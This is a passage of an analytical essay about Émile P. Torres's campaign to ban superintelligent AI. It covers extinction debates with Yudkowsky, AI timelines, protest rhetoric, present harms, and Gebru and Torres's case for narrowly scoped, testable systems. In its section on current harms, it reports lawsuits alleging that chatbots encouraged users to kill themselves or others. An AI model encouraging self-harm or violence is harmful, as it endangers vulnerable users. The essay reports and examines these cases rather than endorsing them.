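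Torres also doesn't explain there how the world would enforce a ban, so Brennan's objection that a moratorium needs some threat of force still stands. Stop AI does have a plan, though it would be extremely hard for a small protest group to carry out. The group wants to get 3.5% of Americans to join peaceful protests and then help people in China and Russia resist their governments. It takes the 3.5% threshold from a study of how movements overthrow tyrannical governments.

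Torres thinks the public would probably vote to end the whole project, and cites a 2026 Pew survey in which half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI and only 10% were more excited than concerned. But people can be concerned about something without wanting to ban it. A more relevant poll, by the Future of Life Institute, found that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. This supports a conditional halt, like the one the institute proposes, rather than a permanent ban.

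Lawmakers have now taken up the idea. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported in September 2026 on bills in the United States and Britain. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, that month. According to a November 2026 article in *Reason*, it would outlaw ASI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. Casar has since made a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, a process Yampolskiy thinks nobody can keep safe, a priority for the next Congress.

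Torres does not seem to have commented publicly on the bill. Its ban on ASI is close to what Torres asked for in 2025, but a later Congress could repeal even a "permanent" ban.

### Do Yudkowsky and Soares fear only final extinction?

Torres agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that the race should stop now, but calls them "no friends of humanity". Torres accuses them of caring only about final extinction, which would leave no posthuman successors, and not about terminal extinction, and of hiding this from readers of their book.

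Torres is right that Yudkowsky and Soares don't oppose ASI forever. In a 2024 report, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, wrote that never building smarter-than-human systems "would be tragic" and that humanity should build them once it knows how to do so safely. Few people would guess this from the title of the pair's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But Torres's claim that they want ASI "as quickly as possible" is misleading, since, according to Arc, Yudkowsky puts the odds of doom at 99.5% and Soares puts them above 95%.

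The evidence about extinction is more mixed. Yudkowsky told the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that he didn't mind being replaced by a better organism, but worried that his replacement wouldn't be better. In another conversation he said he would "ultimately make that trade-off" if sacrificing all of humanity were the only way, and a reliable one, to create superintelligences that cared about each other and had fun. He added that this is not the choice we face. Torres reports the qualification but still concludes that our species doesn't matter to Yudkowsky. But Yudkowsky spoke of a sacrifice and a trade-off, which implies that he thinks he would be giving something up. His remark shows that he values some things more than humanity's survival, which is alarming enough, but not that he places no value on it.

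Torres also quotes Yudkowsky's suggestion that one might "clear all the humans off the Earth" and leave it as a park. Yudkowsky introduced this with "Maybe there's enough real sentiment in people", and did not say that the humans would die. Just before that, he said there was a case for letting living people choose eternal youth without any brain upgrades. He was much less accommodating about future children, and his remarks about them are Torres's best evidence that he would accept terminal extinction. He questioned whether it would be ethical to have a human child if you could have a transhuman one, and compared it to deliberately having a severely disabled child. If everyone agreed with him, Homo sapiens would eventually die out even if nobody was killed.

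Brennan told Religion News Service that Yudkowsky is "one of the most profoundly anti-death people" they have ever met (*Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*, 2026). This fits the quotations, in which Yudkowsky seems to want the people alive now to survive, but not to mind if they or their children stop being Homo sapiens. Torres thinks an upload is only a copy, so in Torres's view some of those people would be dead.

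Even if Torres is right about these two authors, they don't speak for everyone in AI safety, and people can support restrictions on AI without wanting a posthuman utopia. Yudkowsky said that a posthuman future was "always the point" for everyone who had been involved for a long time, but many people have joined since. In 2023 Torres complained that Hinton and Bengio had jumped on the "AI doomer" bandwagon. RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026) reported that by September 2026 Bengio was calling for guardrails like those on nuclear weapons. That month Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, asked governments to act without waiting for another warning. The institute's statement also attracted evangelical leaders, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, who said that AI should "serve humanity,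 not replace it".

### How near is superintelligence?

In the 2025 review Torres wrote, without giving reasons, that they didn't think "we're anywhere close to ASI". That view has become harder to defend. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a task can be, in hours of skilled human work, for a model to complete it half the time. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. In February 2026 *AI 157 Burn the Boats* reported a result of 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but warned that the measurement was very noisy. In November 2026 METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reported that public models could handle up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, models would reach a month of full-time work in less than ten months.

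METR's tasks are largely software tasks, and a model that succeeds only half the time is unreliable, so these results don't show that ASI is close. But software work is a large part of building better AI, and models are improving at it quickly. Wang also points to the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians proved with AI in November 2026 after it had gone unproven for 167 years.

Experts still disagree about whether the singularity has begun. Altman said in July 2026 that we are "in the singularity". The experts in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) disagreed, saying AI could not yet learn as it goes along or make itself smarter. A week later, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that leading AI builders increasingly sided with Altman.

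Torres's argument for a ban concerns what happens if anyone ever builds an ASI, so it doesn't depend on who is right about when ASI will arrive. But the timing affects how soon governments need to act. If ASI were a century away, they could wait to see whether safety research succeeded, but not if it is a few years away. In 2026 Torres wrote that we may have only "a small window of time to fight back", citing the company heads' forecasts that superintelligence will arrive within a few years. Torres did not say whether they now believed those forecasts.

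Newport argues in *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale but Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that the race is dangerous even if nobody can win it, because people who think humanity's fate depends on winning care less about the damage they do along the way. If so, governments have a reason to restrain the companies now, but they could do that with laws against the damage instead of a ban on ASI.

### Protests, boycotts and talk of extinction

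Torres wants people to boycott AI, join protests and call their elected representatives. Torres attended a Stop AI protest in 2025 and advised the group to soften its talk of extinction, fearing it could lead to violence. Stop AI rejects violence, but its members have blocked office entrances and chained doors shut. One of its banners read "AI Will Kill Us All". According to Morgan (2026), by February 2026 the group was also talking about surveillance, autonomous weapons and lost jobs, and one organiser said they didn't want the message to be "all doom".

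In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home, but nobody was hurt. Religion News Service reported that the suspect feared human extinction from AI and had cited Yudkowsky as an influence. It also reported that many AI safety advocates, including Yudkowsky, denounced the attack. The suspect's family and lawyer say he has a history of mental illness, so it is hard to know how much the rhetoric influenced him. Abrams (2026) has since made much the same case that Torres made to Stop AI, in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*.

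Torres doesn't follow that advice in their 2026 essays. In the one calling Altman a pro-extinctionist, published by the end of April, they wrote, "To save our species, we must act now", and warned that "the hour is late". In the essay on tyranny, they wrote that a sane society would shut the companies down and put their CEOs on trial for placing humanity in "imminent mortal danger". Everything Torres asks readers to do is peaceful, and a trial is a lawful way to hold someone responsible. But the advice to Stop AI was about frightening language, and Torres now uses such language about particular people, whereas "AI Will Kill Us All" blames no one by name. Torres also misreports Altman, telling readers that he expects machines to enslave them before their species dies out. If talk of extinction can push a frightened person towards violence, telling that person whom to blame probably increases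 the risk.

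## What does Torres want done about the harms AI causes now?

Torres has said much more about the harms than about how to remedy them. Their most detailed proposal, made with Gebru, is that researchers should stop trying to build a machine that does everything and instead build tools for particular tasks.

### The harms

In early 2024 Torres wrote in Truthdig that they didn't know whether AGI would kill everyone and were "more focused" on harms AI companies had already caused: exploited workers, stolen intellectual property and biased algorithms. Torres's 2026 Truthdig essay on Altman has a longer list, which includes eight wrongful-death lawsuits against OpenAI, episodes of psychosis, deepfakes, lost jobs, pollution from data centres, mass surveillance and the selection of military targets in Iran. Torres gives little evidence for most of these, and some are much better documented than others.

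The treatment of data workers is among the best documented of these harms. Globaia recounts a 2023 Time magazine report that workers in Kenya earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence for OpenAI, which needed the labels to keep such material out of ChatGPT's answers. The workers said the job left them "mentally scarred". In a public discussion with Torres that year, published by Truthdig as *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru described a worker who said that five months of the work had put him in such a state that he lost his family.

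The lawsuits allege that people killed themselves or others after ChatGPT encouraged them. A court would still have to decide how much the chatbot contributed when a person was already in crisis. But the companies had some warning, because in 2023 a man in Belgium reportedly died by suicide after a chatbot encouraged him.

*Newsweek*'s *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reported that Maven, an AI-enabled system made by Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in Iran in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. By late November the Pentagon had not released its findings. So AI helped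 choose targets, as Torres says, but the public doesn't know how far it was responsible for the school strike.

"Theft" is a disputed word for training AI on copyrighted work. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that building a library of pirated copies was not.

Torres put harms like these first because they doubted that AGI would kill everyone and objected to how longtermists compare present suffering with the far future. At the 2023 event, Torres pointed out that the 1.3 billion people in multidimensional poverty are a tiny number next to the longtermists' 10^58 future people. Bostrom has called even the worst disasters of the twentieth century "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life".

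Some influential people reason this way. When someone asked Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, about harms such as biometric surveillance, he replied that once we are all extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. He dismissed the climate damage from data centres, arguing that people won't coordinate to solve climate change, so AGI has the best chance of solving it.

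### What Torres asks of lawmakers

Torres ends the 2026 essay on Altman by asking readers to make elected leaders "do something" about the race to ASI. Torres doesn't say there what the leaders should do, and the request concerns ASI, not the lawsuits or the data centres. Torres doesn't seem to have taken a public position on who should pay when a chatbot contributes to a death, how copyright law should treat training data, where companies may build data centres, state AI laws or the EU's AI Act.

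At the 2023 event, an audience member asked which policies would prevent immediate harm, and Gebru answered. She said companies should reveal what data they train on, prove that they hadn't stolen it, and use people's work only if those people opt in. She also wanted governments to make it harder to exploit the workers who label the data. She added that existing agencies could enforce much of this, since an AI company is in most respects a normal corporation. Torres then said that universities had falsely accused students of using ChatGPT to write their papers, a harm Torres thought people overlooked. Asked later what the public should discuss, Torres said the first step was to understand the ideologies behind the AGI race.

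Torres probably agrees with most of Gebru's list, but they have not campaigned for it as they have for a permanent ban on ASI. The ban would do little about the harms Torres describes in their essay, because a company could obey it while still paying data workers $1.32 an hour and selling targeting software to the Pentagon.

Governments have meanwhile begun to legislate on some of these harms. An EU ban on apps that make fake nude images of people began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. The amendment that introduced the ban also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. High-risk systems include software that sorts job applicants, which can do a lot of damage if it is biased.

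### Why a system should have a defined task

In their *First Monday* paper, Gebru and Torres urge researchers to work on "defined tasks for which we can develop safety protocols". They argue that engineers normally need to know what a product is for, and the conditions in which people will use it, to test whether it works. AGI is supposed to do any task in any circumstances, so engineers have nothing definite to test it against.

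Gebru and Torres also apply this to existing AI models, which they call "unscoped and thus unsafe". One of their examples is Galactica, a language model that Meta advertised in 2022 as able to summarise academic papers and solve maths problems, among other things. Meta withdrew the public demo after three days because users had got it to write authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects including crushed glass and antisemitism.

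A tool is easier to test when its task is defined. Suppose a company makes a tool that translates medicine leaflets from English into Tigrinya, a language of Ethiopia and Eritrea. The company can pick 1,000 sentences at random from real leaflets and ask bilingual nurses to check the translations for mistakes that would change a dose. If the nurses find none, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate of such mistakes is below about 0.3%, because at that rate the chance of getting 1,000 safe sentences would be 0.997^1000, or about 5%.

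This works because the test sentences are the same kind of text the tool will translate. The maker of an everything machine could run the same test, but it wouldn't show how the machine talks to a suicidal teenager. Before release, nobody can take a random sample of everything people will ask.

The company Lesan makes translation tools for Amharic and Tigrinya. According to the United Nations' *Reclaiming open science in the age of AI*, it uses carefully chosen data, takes account of dialects and pays its contributors fairly. In the MacArthur Foundation's *Building a more equitable AI design for underrepresented languages*, Gebru says that an Ethiopian company focused on Ethiopian languages understands their context and the sources of the data. By contrast, the makers of LAION-5B, a set of 5 billion images used to train image generators, had to take it down in 2023 after researchers found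 child sexual abuse material in it.

Lesan's chief technology officer has said that investors walked away because they thought OpenAI and Meta had made the company obsolete. But a 2023 study by Asmelash Teka Hadgu and colleagues found that the big companies' models did badly in Ethiopian languages. Hadgu had an interest in that result because he also co-wrote the paper that introduced Lesan, and general models have improved enormously since the study.

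Anyone could repeat the comparison today, which is a problem for Gebru and Torres. The nurses can check a general model's leaflets the same way they check Lesan's, and if the general model makes fewer dangerous mistakes, the clinic should use it. Gebru and Torres have shown that nobody can certify a model as safe for everything, but that doesn't rule out testing it for a particular use.

A defined task doesn't guarantee safety either. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* discusses a tool made by the health software company Epic to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's internal tests but did much worse in hospitals. The same essay notes that software for predicting crime or child maltreatment mostly uses simple statistical methods that are decades old. These tools have a narrow purpose and did not come from the AGI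 race, but they can still be biased.

### Don't companies already test general models?

Hundreds of millions of people use general models every week, and companies test these models before releasing them. *Safety Cases* (2024), which sets out how developers could argue that an advanced system is safe, describes one method. Testers first list the ways people, or the system itself, could cause a catastrophe. They then design simpler tasks that anyone attempting any of these would have to be able to do, and train the system further to bring out its best performance. If it still fails the tasks, the developer can argue that it isn't capable of causing the catastrophe. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had introduced its own safety cases.

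This partly answers Gebru and Torres, because testers need only a list of disasters, which is much shorter than a list of everything the system might do. But the proposal acknowledges that testers are unlikely to think of every route to disaster, so they have to argue that they are about as good at finding them as the people they are worried about. The argument also fails once a model is good enough to complete the tasks. And a test for catastrophes would not show whether a company's chatbot encourages lonely people to kill themselves.

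After release, companies can take a random sample of real conversations and count the harmful ones, although Gebru and Torres's argument seems to rule this out. With so many users, companies can detect even rare problems. But this makes the public part of the experiment, and a problem that affects one conversation in a million can still hurt a lot of people.

We also don't usually require a general-purpose product to be safe for every purpose. Nobody could test a laptop for everything its owner might do with it. But AI companies advertise their models as tutors and companions, which laptop makers don't do. Lawmakers could adopt a weaker version of the proposal that requires AI companies to name the uses they promote or can see people adopting, test the model for each one, and pay for the damage if they skip the test. This would allow general models while addressing much of what worries Gebru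 and Torres.

Other researchers support Torres's wider complaint about AGI as a goal. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* that talk of AGI was supposed to give researchers a shared goal but has left the field stuck in controversy, because researchers don't agree on what AGI is.

### Torres and the AI ethics critics

Torres's objections to the 2023 pause letter were close to those of Gebru, Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The letter had cited their 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots". In their reply, which Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes, they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to distinguish real from synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype"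 overshadowed them. Axbom (2023) quotes them as saying they weren't surprised to see such a letter from a longtermist organisation that looked forward to "radically enhanced posthumans". In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they called instead for regulation that makes companies transparent and accountable and prevents them from exploiting workers.

Two years later, the AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* argued that whether ChatGPT is useful matters less than whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society. The institute calls AGI a mythology that hides how shallow today's models are, and "the argument to end all other arguments", because people can use it to justify almost any sacrifice. It also notes that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits.

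Torres agrees with these critics about the companies' power, the harm the companies do and the influence of longtermists, but disagrees with many of them about superintelligence. Torres now thinks an ASI its makers couldn't control would probably kill everyone, and campaigns to stop anyone from building one. Many AI ethics critics think this concern is a distraction or a fantasy.

In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, an episode of their podcast, Bender and Hanna (2026) were dismayed that Sanders had hosted a panel on the existential threat of AI. Bender said that superintelligence is "never gonna happen". Alex Hanna, who directs research at DAIR, complained that Sanders mentioned data centres and labour only in passing. Their guest Maréchal, a technology policy researcher, thought the panel blamed AI for things that people do. She also used an essay by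 Torres on kinds of pro-extinctionism to mock a panellist who seemed to her both terrified of superintelligence and thrilled by it. But Torres had been calling for a ban on superintelligence since 2025, and Sanders introduced a bill to ban it four months after the episode.

Hanna is sceptical of reports of rapid progress because they rely on benchmarks, which may not reflect real work. On one coding test the best score rose from 2% in late 2023 to 93.9% in 2026, and a listener suggested that the answers had leaked into the training data. Such a leak may explain some of the rise, but METR has since found that models can also handle long tasks from a new, harder set. The AI Now Institute cites a 2025 survey in which 76% of nearly 500 AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. The survey result covers only one route to AGI and predates the most impressive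 results. None of this evidence supports the claim that AGI will never be built, so Torres's warning about what would happen if it were built still stands.

### Does talk of extinction help the companies?

The AI Now Institute argues that warnings about extinction make flawed systems look all-powerful, which encourages people to use them and feeds the idea that the United States must build them before China does. Musk's record lends this argument some support. He warned about AGI for years, helped to found OpenAI, signed the pause letter in March 2023 and launched xAI within months.

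But Musk was offering to build AGI himself, whereas Torres wants to make building ASI illegal. An investor who expected Torres to succeed would sell their OpenAI shares. The objection is stronger when Torres cites company heads' forecasts as a reason to hurry, because a reader who doubts that a ban will pass may remember only that superintelligence is coming soon. The institute doesn't measure how many people react this way.

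Torres can also describe AI as powerful and dangerous without advertising AGI, because they think AI can advance quickly and do great harm without bringing AGI any nearer. Maven can speed up a bombing campaign without general intelligence, and an app can make fake nudes without it. The critics risk understating what AI can do. If they insist that models are shallow, they will find it harder to explain why illustrators and translators are losing work to AI. They could reply that employers will accept worse work if it is cheap enough. That is surely true in some cases, but a model that does the job well is a bigger threat to workers.

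Hanna also worries, more practically, that concern about extinction takes up lawmakers' time. For example, she says SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from AI that the governor vetoed in 2024, crowded out laws on discrimination, labour, copyright and data. A bill on discrimination by automated systems did fail that year, but California also passed AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, much as Gebru had asked.

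Warnings about extinction have reached people in power. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, note that the president of the European Commission repeated one to the European Parliament, and that Bengio later chaired a working group on the EU's code of practice for AI. But Sanders has not dropped his older concerns. A few weeks before the panel, he held a press conference on AI with leaders of unions for nurses, teachers, flight attendants and car workers. Maréchal, who attended, thought he was "really on point" apart from a few remarks about doom. Torres could likewise ask lawmakers for Gebru's protections along with the ban.
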